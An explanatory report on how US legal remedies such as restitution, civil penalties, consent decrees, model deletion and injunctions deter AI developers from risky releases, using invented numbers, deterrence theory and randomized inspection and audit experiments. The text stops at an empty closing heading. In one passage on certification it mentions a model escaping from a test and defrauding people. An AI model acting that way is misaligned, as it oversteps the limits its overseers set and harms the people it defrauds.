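# Which legal remedies deter dangerous AI deployment when harms are spread across many people

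## Diffuse harms, rare disasters and the five remedies

A legal remedy is what a court or public agency can order when someone has broken the law or, in some cases, is about to. It may require them to repay money, pay a fine, delete something or stop doing something. Remedies compensate victims, but they also deter violations, because the prospect of a legal consequence influences people who have not broken the law. Specific deterrence affects the firm that was sanctioned, and general deterrence affects other firms. For companies that develop and release AI systems, most deterrence has to be general, because specific deterrence begins only after a firm has done something bad enough to be sanctioned.

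A sanction can deter a developer only if the developer expects it, and the record so far gives developers modest reason to. Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, used a language model, which they checked against human coders, to record what followed 1,060 incidents from a public repository of AI harms. Legal action followed about 17% of the incidents. Fines, prosecutions or other punishments followed 11%, compensation 6%, and the retirement of a product or feature 4%. These shares may understate the odds of punishment for a violation, because some of the incidents probably broke no law and few of the lawsuits had ended by the time of the study. But the repository depends on news reports, and *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) points out that no system yet tracks AI harms, so any count of them is a minimum. Harms that no journalist noticed presumably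 drew even fewer sanctions.

### Two ways for a harm to escape the courts

Diffuse harm is harm spread over so many people that each one's loss is too small, or too hard to trace, to be worth a lawsuit. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* gives the example of shared pricing software that allegedly produced cartel-like coordination of rents. Suppose, using invented numbers, that such software adds $20 a month to a million leases. Each tenant loses $240 a year, too little to pay for much of a lawyer's time, and can't easily know what the rent would otherwise have been. Together the tenants lose $240 million a year.

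A rare disaster is a harm with a low yearly probability and a very large loss if it happens. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) mentions AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure and miscalculation in AI-assisted nuclear command systems. Suppose a general-purpose model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of helping an attacker shut down a national power grid, and the loss would be $240 billion. The average loss is again $240 million a year.

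A court cannot treat these two risks alike, though an insurer might. The tenants have already suffered a loss that an economist could estimate, but no single tenant has a good reason to sue. A power grid disaster would give everyone a reason to sue, but in 999 years out of 1,000 there is no loss to sue over. In the remaining year the loss may far exceed the developer's assets, and *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) repeats the economist Steven Shavell's point that a party will disregard any liability above its assets. Diffuse harm therefore calls for someone who can combine many small claims, while a rare disaster calls for a legal order that can take effect before the loss.

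The categories partly overlap. Tran also counts slow cultural, informational and environmental damage among AI's potentially catastrophic harms, and such harm would be both enormous and nearly impossible for any one person to sue over.

### The five remedies

The definitions below follow US law and draw mostly on the powers of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection and competition agency, because the FTC has used all five remedies.

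| Remedy | Who can ask for it | What they must show | What sets its size or scope | Can it act before harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restitution | Victims, singly or as a class; federal agencies; state attorneys general | A violation that cost the victims money or enriched the wrongdoer | The loss, or the wrongdoer's gain | No |
| Civil penalty | Federal agencies; state attorneys general | Breach of a rule, statute or earlier order, sometimes with knowledge; no loss | A legal maximum per violation | Yes, if a rule forbids the risky conduct itself |
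| Consent decree | An agency or other plaintiff, with the firm's agreement | Nothing at trial; the FTC needs "reason to believe" there was a violation | Negotiation | Only before the next violation |
| Algorithmic disgorgement | Chiefly the FTC | Unlawful data collection or unlawful use of a model | Whatever the firm built from the data | Before further use, but only once a model exists |
| Injunction | Agencies; states; private parties who face imminent harm | A violation under way or about to happen, or an imminent risk of injury | The court's judgment of what will prevent the harm | Yes |

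Restitution returns money to the people harmed, measured by their loss or by what the wrongdoer took from them. The FTC lost its main way of obtaining it in 2021. A district court had relied on Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency seek injunctions, to make a payday lender pay $1.27 billion (Justia, *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission*, 2021). The Supreme Court held unanimously that the section does not allow such awards, in part because it refers only to injunctions (Congressional Research Service, *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*). According to the FTC's overview of its powers (2025), the agency can still use Section 19 of the same act against a firm that broke one of its trade regulation rules. Otherwise it must first win an administrative case, wait for all appeals to end, and then show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was "dishonest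 or fraudulent." A developer whose product causes a new kind of diffuse harm will often have broken no existing rule, and may have been careless without being dishonest.

Profit disgorgement is restitution measured by the wrongdoer's gain. It looks well suited to diffuse harm because nobody has to calculate each victim's small loss. In *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), a penny-stock fraud case, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) need not prove that investors lost money, only that their legally protected interests were interfered with. The decision interprets securities statutes, though, and gives the FTC no new power. Under an earlier case, the award also cannot exceed the wrongdoer's net profits, and the money must go to victims. The justices left open what happens when distributing the money is not feasible, a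 likely problem when victims are numerous and their shares tiny. The amounts can still be large. *Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement* (Cadigan, Shah and Skey, 2026) reports $10.8 billion in SEC orders for disgorgement and interest in fiscal 2025, although a single long-running action accounted for much of it.

A civil penalty is money that a rule-breaker pays to the state, whether or not anyone proves a loss. The FTC must ask a federal court for it, and can do so mainly when a firm violates an order against it, breaks a trade regulation rule that it knew or should have known about, or knowingly copies a practice that the agency has already condemned in a litigated case against someone else. The eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*, part of the online federal rulebook, sets the maximum for violating an order at $53,088 per violation. If a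 court counted each affected user as one violation, the maximum would rise with the number of users, as diffuse harm does. But a company that deceives people in a way no rule, statute or earlier case covers faces no FTC penalty the first time. Against rare disasters, the value of a penalty depends on whether lawmakers have written a rule about precautions, such as a duty to test a model before release, because a firm can be penalized for breaking that kind of rule even in a year when nothing goes wrong.

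A consent decree, which here includes the FTC's consent orders, is a settlement that a court or agency order makes binding, usually with years of reporting and audit duties. The firm signs without admitting liability and gives up its right to appeal, and the agency takes public comments for thirty days before deciding whether to make the order final. Once it is final, each breach can lead to a civil penalty. The decree therefore supplies the earlier order that was missing at the first offence, but only against the firm that signed it.

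Algorithmic disgorgement, or model deletion, is an order to delete models that a firm built with improperly obtained data or used unlawfully. The law firm Locke Lord traces it to the FTC's 2019 case over Cambridge Analytica, where the order covered algorithms that "originated, in whole or in part" from the improperly obtained data. Because the scope depends on the data a model was derived from, the firm's loss may be much larger or smaller than the harm. Locke Lord suggests that the agency may have turned to such orders because critics said fines had not deterred large technology companies. *The Law of Stop* (2026) identifies only two legal instruments for a capability that already exists, destroying the model and prohibiting its use, and names verification as the central difficulty.

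An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and a court can punish disobedience as contempt. Where a statute allows it, a regulator can suspend a product to similar effect. The FTC can seek an injunction when it believes that a firm "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. Private parties face a harder test. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit-reporting case, the U.S. Supreme Court's majority accepted that a person exposed to a risk of future harm may seek an injunction if the risk is "sufficiently imminent and substantial." A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a blackout may be substantial, but it is hard to call imminent. Because the FTC's test concerns the violation, if a law forbids releasing an untested model, the FTC or another regulator with similar powers could go to court just before release without proving that a disaster is near.

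### Why private suits fall short

The most obvious obstacle is the small size of each claim, and a generous statute does not always remove it. Antitrust law lets private parties claim three times their damages, which would raise the hypothetical tenant's claim from $240 to only $720. The FTC's overview lists no private claim for unfair or deceptive practices under the FTC Act. Companies also limit their liability in their terms of service. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* notes that the people most likely to use AI legal advice, because they cannot afford a lawyer, are the least able to sue when it fails them.

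A second obstacle in US federal courts is standing. Under Article III of the Constitution, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury, caused by the defendant, that the court can remedy. *TransUnion* shows how much of a diffuse claim this requirement can remove. The credit bureau had placed alerts in the files of 8,185 people, marking them as potential matches to names on a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. A jury awarded each of them $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, more than $60 million in all, and an appeals court cut the total to about $40 million.

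By five votes to four, the U.S. Supreme Court then held that only people whom a violation has concretely harmed can sue for damages in federal court. TransUnion had used the same procedures for everyone in the class, but only 1,853 members qualified on the main claim, because TransUnion had sent their reports to potential creditors. The other 6,332 had the same kind of alert in files that no creditor had received, which the majority compared to a defamatory letter left in its writer's desk drawer. At the appeals court's rate of roughly $4,900 a person, damages would fall from $40 million to about $9 million, though the justices sent the case back without setting a new sum.

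The majority's reasoning extends beyond this case. If Congress could let uninjured people sue, almost anyone could enforce almost any federal law, and the justices thought the executive branch, which answers to voters, should choose which violations to pursue. They imagined a resident of Hawaii suing over a factory's pollution in Maine. A citizen who sues an AI developer for skipping a required safety test is in much the same position, at least until the danger is imminent. Article III does not bind state courts, so some of these claims may survive there.

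The rule's effect on deterrence depends on how many of the injured people sue. If everyone whose report went out sued and recovered the full harm, a careless credit bureau would still pay the right amount on average. But most people will not sue over small losses, and statutory damages for the whole class had been one way to make up the shortfall.

The third obstacle is proving what caused a harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, partly because companies do not fully disclose how they manage risk. It also notes that responsibility is divided among model developers, application builders, deployers and users. In Tran's example, a Southeast Asian firm builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model. If the chatbot gives bad advice, the local firm's liability is fairly clear, but the American company's is unsettled.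 European lawmakers have tried to help claimants with a revised Product Liability Directive, but a proposed AI Liability Directive did not pass.

Class actions address the first obstacle by pooling claims, and they can produce money. Xiao and colleagues record a $2.5 million settlement by the delivery company DoorDash over misleading tipping practices. Class actions help less with the other two obstacles, because every class member needs standing to recover damages and the class still has to prove causation. State attorneys general can sue on behalf of residents, including for triple damages in antitrust cases, and federal agencies can sue without having been injured themselves. The FTC's definition of an unfair practice includes one that is "likely to cause" substantial injury. In Xiao and colleagues' data, regulators and other government bodies accounted for 101 of the 114 cases that ended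 in punishment. But public enforcers choose which cases to bring, so a developer deciding how carefully to test a model has to guess whether they would pursue it.

### What would count as evidence of deterrence

Evidence of deterrence must show that firms behave differently because they expect a sanction. To test specific deterrence, researchers could compare a firm's behavior before and after a sanction with the behavior of similar firms that received none. To test general deterrence, they could check whether the other firms changed too, or compare firms that a new law covers with firms just outside it. These comparisons matter because a developer may add safeguards for other reasons, such as customers' demands or fear of bad publicity. When harm is diffuse, researchers can sometimes measure it directly, for example through rents or error rates, if someone collects the data.

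Disaster records mostly cannot show whether a law prevents rare disasters. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 1% a year and a new law cuts it to 0.5%, which would be a large success. The chance of ten years without a disaster is then about 95% with the law and 90% without it, so a disaster-free decade is almost no evidence that the law worked. Even a disaster-free century would have a 61% chance with the law and a 37% chance without it.

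Researchers can instead observe precautions every year: how much testing a developer does before release, whether it delays or withholds a model because of the results, and what it spends on security. These measures can mislead, since a firm can add paperwork without reducing the danger. Near misses, incidents that did little damage but showed a risk of much more, reflect the danger more directly and happen more often than disasters. They are hard to count, however, because a law that penalizes concealment may increase reports of near misses while the real number falls.

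## What economic theory predicts for each remedy

Economists who study deterrence assume that a firm skips a precaution when doing so saves more than the expected penalty, which is the size of the sanction multiplied by the probability that someone imposes it and collects. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, modelled the number of offences as a function of the probability of conviction, the punishment if convicted, and other influences, such as what the offender could earn legally. In this theory, offenders have the same basic motives as other people but face different costs and benefits.

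Whether a likely small fine or an unlikely large one deters more depends on the offender's attitude to risk. Someone indifferent to risk responds only to the probability multiplied by the fine, so a 10% chance of a $1 million fine deters them exactly as well as a 1% chance of a $10 million fine. Someone who dislikes risk fears the rare large fine more, and someone who enjoys risk fears it less. People with experience of the courts commonly believe that certainty deters more than severity, and Becker pointed out that his theory would then imply that offenders enjoy risk. Economists usually treat companies as indifferent to risk, which means that only the probability multiplied by the fine affects how well they are deterred.

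Becker argued that when offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and fine those few enormously. Catching offenders costs money, while a fine costs society almost nothing because it only moves money from the offender to the treasury. One obstacle, which Becker mentions, is that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment looks excessive. Another is that nobody can pay more than they own, which matters a great deal for disasters.

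### An invented case

Suppose an AI developer with $20 billion in assets can spend $200 million a year on a precaution, such as better security around a model that could help someone attack a power grid. The precaution cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. This reduces the expected harm by $500 million a year, so the precaution is worth its cost to society.

If victims always won in court and the firm could always pay, the firm would buy the precaution, because skipping it would add $500 million a year to its expected liability. But victims may fail to prove what caused the disaster. Suppose a court would find the firm liable only half the time. A firm that could pay in full would still buy the precaution, because skipping it would add $250 million a year to its expected liability. The firm with $20 billion would expect to pay only 0.5% × 50% × $20 billion, or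 $50 million a year, so it would skip the precaution and come out $150 million a year ahead.

Expected liability falls both when a defendant might escape a lawsuit and when it might be unable to pay a judgment. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, criticize economists for using "disappearing defendant" and "judgment proof" as synonyms when the terms describe these two different problems. A larger award can make up for the chance of escape, but not for a defendant's inability to pay.

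### Multiplying damages

When injurers can escape liability, the standard correction is to set damages at the harm divided by the probability that the injurer has to pay. If that probability is one in four, damages should be four times the harm, so that the injurer pays for the full harm on average. *Punitive Damages* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) concludes that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. According to Calandrillo (2012), US courts generally require reprehensible or intentional conduct before they award punitive damages, a requirement he finds economically unjustified. He argues that a merely careless firm that has often escaped liability should pay extra, and that enormous awards for offensive behavior alone can backfire.

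This correction suits diffuse harm. In the earlier example, pricing software costs a million tenants a total of $240 million a year. If the software firm has a one-in-ten chance of having to repay that money, its expected payment is $24 million. Multiplying damages by ten raises the award to $2.4 billion, which a firm with $20 billion could afford, and raises the expected payment to the full $240 million. The triple damages that US antitrust law allows would raise the expected payment only to $72 million, because tripling fully makes up for missed cases only if victims win at least one time in three.

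In the power grid example, the multiplier should be two, which makes the award $200 billion. A firm able to pay that would face an extra expected cost of $500 million, equal to the expected harm. The firm with $20 billion would still expect to pay $50 million.

### When the firm cannot pay

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) models how limited assets affect the care an injurer takes. The injurer spends x on care, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. If an accident causes a loss L, the best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)L. An injurer with assets y, less than L, who is indifferent to risk and liable for every accident minimizes x + p(x)y instead, and so spends too little. With few enough assets, the injurer takes no care at all. An earlier model by J. S. Summers (1983) reached the same result for injurers indifferent to risk who could not buy insurance.

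Once a loss exceeds the injurer's assets, any further loss doesn't affect its decision, so the firm in the invented case would treat a $1 trillion disaster the same way as a $100 billion one. Greater wealth raises this threshold. With a 50% chance of liability, a firm needs $80 billion in assets before it buys the $200 million precaution.

The threshold also depends on the type of liability. Under strict liability a firm pays for the accidents it causes even if it was careful, while under negligence it pays only if it took less than reasonable care. Shavell showed that negligence gives a poor injurer a stronger incentive to take care, because adequate care removes its liability entirely, rather than just making an accident less likely. In the invented case, a firm that took the precaution would owe nothing under negligence, and one that skipped it would face liability for the full 1% chance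 of disaster. Skipping would then cost the $20 billion firm an expected $100 million, twice as much as under strict liability but still too little to make it buy the precaution. A firm with $50 billion would buy it under negligence, where skipping would cost an expected $250 million, but not under strict liability, where skipping would add only $125 million. This assumes that courts can tell whether a developer took reasonable care.

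Negligence has less effect on the decision whether to release the model at all. A firm can't pay more in damages than it owns, so a dangerous activity can be profitable for the firm even when the expected harm exceeds the benefit. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. In the invented case, the $20 billion firm would release its model without the precaution if the release earned it more than $100 million a year, even though the release would impose $1 billion a year in expected harm on everyone else.

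However, care is slightly cheaper for a firm that may go bankrupt, because money it spends on care can't be lost in a judgment. Trout (2025) reviews this argument in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* and agrees with Shavell that the effect matters little when accidents are improbable. With the invented numbers, it lowers the $200 million cost of the precaution by about $500,000.

One of several fixes Shavell considered is compulsory insurance, which would make a firm pay for the expected loss in advance through its premium. The $20 billion firm wouldn't buy full cover voluntarily, since four-fifths of it would be for losses the firm would never bear. If the law forced it to buy $100 billion of cover, a fair premium would be $500 million a year without the precaution and $250 million with it, and the saving would more than pay for the precaution. But if the insurer can't see whether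 the firm takes care, the premium is the same either way and the firm has no reason to be careful. Required insurance could then make matters worse, because without it the firm would at least fear losing its own $20 billion.

Besides insurance, Shavell (2005) analyzed requiring firms to hold a minimum level of assets. A firm with assets at least equal to the possible harm has the right incentives. However, as he argued in 1986, such a rule excludes firms that could easily pay the expected loss but not the worst one. The law can also hold a parent company liable if it has money and can control the firm, or it can threaten individuals with prison, which works on people whose assets are too small for a fine to matter.

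### Liability or safety rules

A government can instead order firms to take precautions. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine whether this works better than liability. Two usually favor liability. Firms tend to know more about their own risks than officials do, and courts act only when someone sues, while regulators have to supervise everybody. The other two favor regulation, because an injurer may be unable to pay and it's possible that nobody will sue.

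Ignorance is still a serious problem for an AI regulator. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that officials in complex technical fields find it hard not to defer to the companies they oversee. An official who doesn't know that the $200 million precaution exists can't require it. One who overestimates the danger might require a $600 million precaution that prevents only $500 million in expected harm.

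Liability and regulation can also work together. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983) finds that neither is always better and that using both is often best. In the invented case, a safety rule can make the firm buy the precaution, but the firm then pays nothing toward the $500 million a year of expected harm that remains, so it has too little reason to look for further precautions or reconsider the release. Liability charges it for at least part of that harm.

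### The same case under each remedy

**Restitution** comes only after the disaster, and this timing limits it more than the weaknesses of courts do. Even if victims always won, skipping the precaution would add only 0.5% × $20 billion, or $100 million, to the firm's expected liability. Easier lawsuits and larger awards can't raise that to the $200 million the firm saves by skipping the precaution. Profit disgorgement could in principle come earlier, since the firm gains as soon as it does so. But if the authorities have a 30% chance of detecting the breach and can take back only the $200 million, the firm expects to lose $60 million. Because disgorgement takes back only the gain, the firm profits on average whenever it has some chance of escaping.

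**A civil penalty** can be imposed before a disaster occurs. A penalty capped at $1 million would not deter the firm even if detection were certain, because paying it every year is far cheaper than taking the precaution. To enforce a duty to take the precaution, an uncapped penalty must at least equal the cost of complying divided by the probability of detection, or about $667 million if that probability is 30%. If the firm expects to settle for half the penalty, the penalty must be $1.33 billion. At the FTC's maximum per violation, a court would have to count about 12,600 violations to reach $667 million.

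Becker's argument for rare, heavy punishment applies here only up to a point, because the firm can lose at most $20 billion. Authorities therefore need at least a 1% chance each year of catching the breach, which is a modest standard for an inspector. A sanction imposed only after a disaster can't meet that requirement, because skipping the precaution raises the chance of disaster by only 0.5 percentage points.

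**An injunction or suspension** costs the firm the profits it would have made. If the product earns $2 billion a year, a 30% chance of a six-month halt costs the firm an expected $300 million, which is enough to deter it, while a 30% chance of a three-month halt costs an expected $150 million, which is not. Unlike a fine, a halt also removes the danger while it lasts, but customers lose the product too. In Becker's accounting of social losses, fines cost society about nothing, whereas most other punishments hurt people besides the offender. If a regulator checks every model before release, the firm can't earn anything from a model until it buys the precaution, so the size of the sanction hardly matters.

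**A consent decree** does little to deter a firm that hasn't signed one. If the reporting and audits it requires cost $100 million, a 30% chance of having to accept them is an expected cost of $30 million. Once a firm has signed, though, audits may raise the chance of detecting the next breach. If that chance rises from 30% to 60%, the penalty needed to deter a breach falls from $667 million to $333 million.

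**Algorithmic disgorgement** can be the harshest of the five. A 30% chance of losing a model worth $3 billion is an expected loss of $900 million. But if the law doesn't allow deletion for a missing safety precaution, the threat gives the firm no added reason to buy one. The deterrent also shrinks as the model ages. If a replacement is nearly ready and the old model is worth only another $500 million, the expected loss falls to $150 million and the firm skips the precaution, even though the old model may be as dangerous as before.

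| Remedy, with the invented terms | Expected cost of skipping | Does the firm buy the $200 million precaution? | Must the disaster happen first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restitution, firm with $20 billion | $50 million | No | Yes |
| Restitution, firm able to pay in full | $250 million | Yes | Yes |
| Doubled damages, firm with $20 billion | $50 million | No | Yes |
| Penalty capped at $1 million, 30% detection | $0.3 million | No | No |
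| Penalty of $700 million for breach of a safety duty, 30% detection | $210 million | Yes | No |
| Six-month halt, 30% detection | $300 million | Yes | No |
| First consent decree, 30% detection | $30 million | No | No |
| Deletion of a $3 billion model, 30% detection | $900 million, or nothing if the law allows deletion only for other wrongs | Only if the law covers safety breaches | No |

Every remedy that works for the $20 billion firm needs a legal duty to take the precaution and someone who can notice when the firm hasn't taken it. But the rent software causes harm every year, so little is lost by waiting for the harm to happen, and a well-chosen multiple of restitution can deter as well as a penalty.

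### Punitive damages after a near miss

Some legal scholars hope to make liability work for rare disasters anyway. Ball cites a 2024 article by Gabriel Weil on using tort law, the law of civil wrongs, against catastrophic AI risk. Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of a disaster before one happens. When a developer causes a smaller harm that it can pay for, and the same conduct risked an uninsurable catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages reflecting that larger risk.

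In the invented case, skipping the precaution adds $500 million a year in expected harm, and ordinary liability charges the firm only $50 million of that. Suppose that skipping it also adds 10 percentage points to the yearly chance of a near miss, a break-in that does $10 million of damage before someone stops it, and that a court finds the firm liable half the time. Collecting the missing $450 million would then take punitive damages of $9 billion each time the firm is found liable, though about $3 billion would be enough to make it buy the precaution. The firm has the money for either, so in theory the proposal overcomes the limit on assets.

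This remedy depends on near misses happening often enough. If skipping the precaution raised the yearly chance of a near miss by less than about 1.5 percentage points, even an award that took all of the firm's $20 billion would not deter the firm from skipping it. The remedy would provide no deterrence against a danger that produces no near misses.

Courts would also have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. A jury that believed the added risk was 5 percentage points instead of 0.5 would award roughly ten times too much and bankrupt the firm over $10 million of damage. Such awards are unlikely under present law. Punitive damages require reprehensible conduct, a rule Calandrillo criticizes, and most careless developers' conduct would not qualify. Ball notes that many states have capped punitive damages.

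A firm facing a $9 billion award over a $10 million incident would also have a strong reason to hide the incident. With a 50% chance of being found liable, it would pay $4.5 billion on average if it reported. If investigators uncover 30% of hidden incidents, the penalty for hiding one would have to exceed $10 billion, on top of the award, to make reporting less expensive than hiding.

### Strict liability and records

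Another group of proposals is meant to raise the chance that a court finds the developer liable. Tran lists strict liability and pooled compensation funds among the principles that AI law could borrow from fields such as nuclear energy, but does not propose a particular design. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) propose that frontier developers document their risks, the trade-offs they made and their reasons, so that outsiders can check safety claims.

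They also argue that voluntary standards already have some legal force in the United States, because courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, not just by what was common. They cite a 1932 case in which a court faulted a tugboat for lacking a working radio receiver, although most tugs lacked one, because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, a court could find the firm in the invented case negligent, since it saved $200 million by adding $500 million of expected harm.

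Suppose strict liability and good records together raise the chance of liability from 50% to 90%. A firm that can pay in full then expects to pay an extra $450 million if it skips the precaution, which is close to the true harm. The $20 billion firm expects to pay only $90 million extra, so it still skips the precaution. These reforms therefore make it harder to escape liability but don't fix the insolvency problem. Records may help regulators more than victims. If they let inspectors detect a missing precaution 60% of the time instead of 30%, they halve the penalty needed for deterrence, even in years without a disaster.

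Kierans and colleagues also expect records to recoup their cost by reducing the liability of responsible developers. This works under negligence, where evidence of care is a defense. Strict liability has no such defense, so a record mostly helps the people suing, and a developer would keep a candid one only if the law required it. Even a required record may follow the rules while leaving out important facts. The same article cites research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima accident, which found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts behind formally correct procedures.

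### Certification in exchange for protection

Ball instead proposes that the government authorize private bodies to certify frontier developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certification would be voluntary and would protect a developer from tort claims over customers' misuse of its models. Several certifiers would compete, with safeguards to keep them from lowering their standards to attract developers. Developers would remain liable for some accidents of their own, such as a model escaping from a test and defrauding people.

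He opposes liability for misuse partly because he expects AI to become a foundation for other activity, as the telephone did, and nobody sues the phone company over a fraud committed by telephone. Negligence also depends on whether a harm was foreseeable, and he doubts that anyone could say which uses of a general intelligence are unforeseeable. His other objections are to the tort system. Most tort suits end in dismissal or settlement and so set no precedent, juries award very different sums for similar injuries, and only about half of the money reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% in the federal program for vaccine injuries.

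The plan's weakness is that a firm unable to pay for a disaster in full has little reason to join, because protection from disaster claims is worth little to it. Suppose the disaster in the invented case would come from misuse and certification requires the $200 million precaution. Without a certificate, the $20 billion firm skips the precaution and expects to pay $100 million a year in liability. With one, it pays $200 million for the precaution and nothing in liability, so it declines. A firm able to pay in full would join, but it would have bought the precaution without the plan.

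The firm would find joining worthwhile if it also expected to spend more than $100 million a year on lawsuits over ordinary fraud and other small misuses, since joining would protect it from those suits. It would then take the precaution as well. The plan would protect against a rare harm by giving firms immunity for frequent ones, whose victims would lose their claims. Developers would look for the certifier with the cheapest standard, so whether the plan improves safety depends on how well the government polices the certifiers.

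Kierans and colleagues draw a contrary lesson from nuclear power, where operators with inadequate security stay liable for harm that third parties cause. But they also admire the 1957 Price-Anderson Act, which capped the industry's liability, as a way to encourage firms to accept strict safety standards. A cap has the same weakness as Ball's immunity, because it doesn't benefit a firm whose assets are worth less than the cap.

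### Too much deterrence, and races between developers

Liability can also be too heavy. Ball describes a panic in the US insurance market in the 1980s, when makers of vaccines and airplanes, among others, found cover unaffordable or unavailable, and Congress created the vaccine program partly to keep manufacturers in business. In theory, a developer that pays for all the harm it causes but receives only part of the benefit will release too little. Suppose a model earns its developer $300 million a year and gives everyone else benefits worth $2 billion, while the precaution and the remaining expected harm cost $700 million. Society gains $1.6 billion a year from the model, but a developer that bore the full cost would withdraw it.

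Limited assets have the opposite effect, so the same rule can deter a rich developer too much and a poor one too little. A penalty for lacking a specific precaution carries less of this risk if the precaution is worth its cost, because the developer can avoid the penalty by spending $200 million without abandoning the model.

Customers who fear a dangerous product will pay less for it, which gives developers a reason to take care apart from the law. Trout points out that this incentive is much weaker when the victims are strangers, as they would be in an attack on a power grid. He also says frontier developers are racing for market share, which they may see as a matter of survival, and argues that they underinvest in safety research because its costs come early and rivals share the benefits. He proposes a narrow insurance mandate for catastrophic risks, probably through a specialized insurer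 owned by the developers themselves. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though it did not fund the research.

Suppose the precaution delays a release by three months and a rival takes $1 billion of profit in the meantime. The cost of the precaution rises from $200 million to $1.2 billion, so at 30% detection the penalty has to rise from $667 million to $4 billion. If the rival has to take the same precaution, and the firm believes that it will, most of the extra cost disappears and a much smaller penalty is enough. A rule that binds every developer can therefore deter with a smaller penalty than a consent decree that binds one. This advantage shrinks when the rival is in a country that doesn't apply the rule, because the firm still expects to lose the $1 billion.

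## What experiments show about fines, liability and audits

The calculations above assume that firms respond to the size of a sanction multiplied by its probability. Researchers have tested parts of that assumption by imposing inspections, fines or liability on some firms or people and not others, usually at random. Without random selection, inspected firms would show more violations because regulators tend to inspect places they already suspect, and inspections would look ineffective or even harmful.

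### Random inspections

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that the state's safety regulator randomly picked for inspection with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. The inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs, according to Levine's (2012) testimony to Congress. The researchers detected no loss of sales, jobs or wages. The drop in injuries probably wasn't caused by firms no longer reporting minor ones, because that would have raised the average cost of the injuries they still reported. These figures imply that the average cost was about a fifth lower.

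The study probably misses part of the deterrent effect, because the regulator could have inspected either group and both faced the same threat beforehand. The difference between them comes from the visit itself, which combines specific deterrence with information about hazards that managers may not have noticed.

Extra inspections achieved much less in the Indian state of Gujarat. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to double the inspection rate for one group of plants, assigning the extra visits at random. J-PAL, a poverty research centre, reports a sample of 960 plants. In an earlier version of the study, Duflo and colleagues reported that plants in this group were more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited, but complied only slightly more.

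Duflo and colleagues blame poor targeting. When the regulator chose which plants to visit, it inspected half of them less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year, so many of the random visits went to plants it had chosen to leave alone. In simulations, they estimated that the visits the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits, even though it had poor information about which plants polluted. Doubling the chance of detection doubles the expected penalty only if the inspectors' findings lead to a costly sanction, and a citation for a modest breach may not lead to one.

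### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Gujarat also requires its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a private firm, which the plant normally hires and pays. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that auditors reported 93% of plants as meeting the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but independent engineers' readings showed that 59% were over it. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost the auditor roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors probably skipped some measurements.

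The researchers changed the system for about half of 473 plants. They assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers made unannounced visits to recheck 20% of the readings. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, from 35,000 rupees per audit for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the plants in the reformed group, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest auditors.

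This bears on Becker's argument for rare, heavy punishment. Under the old rules, a dishonest auditor could lose its certification, a severe sanction, but almost nobody was checking. The reform added a modest loss of pay and made checks much more likely. It also changed who chose and paid the auditor, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the checks. There are two hints that the checks mattered. Reported pollution jumped just when accuracy pay began, and auditors who had recently had a surprise recheck at a plant outside the reform then reported more accurately at such plants.

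Plants also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely plants' readings vary). The estimate drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 if a few extremely high readings count for less. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest fifth of readings, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. The regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit, so honest audits reduced pollution mainly where a serious penalty was likely.

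An AI developer that hires its own safety evaluator creates the same conflict of interest. Assigning evaluators and paying them from a common fund would be easy to copy, but rechecking their results would be harder. An engineer can measure emissions from the same chimney ten days later, while a second evaluator needs access to the same version of the model and a test that gives consistent results.

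### When a fine becomes a price

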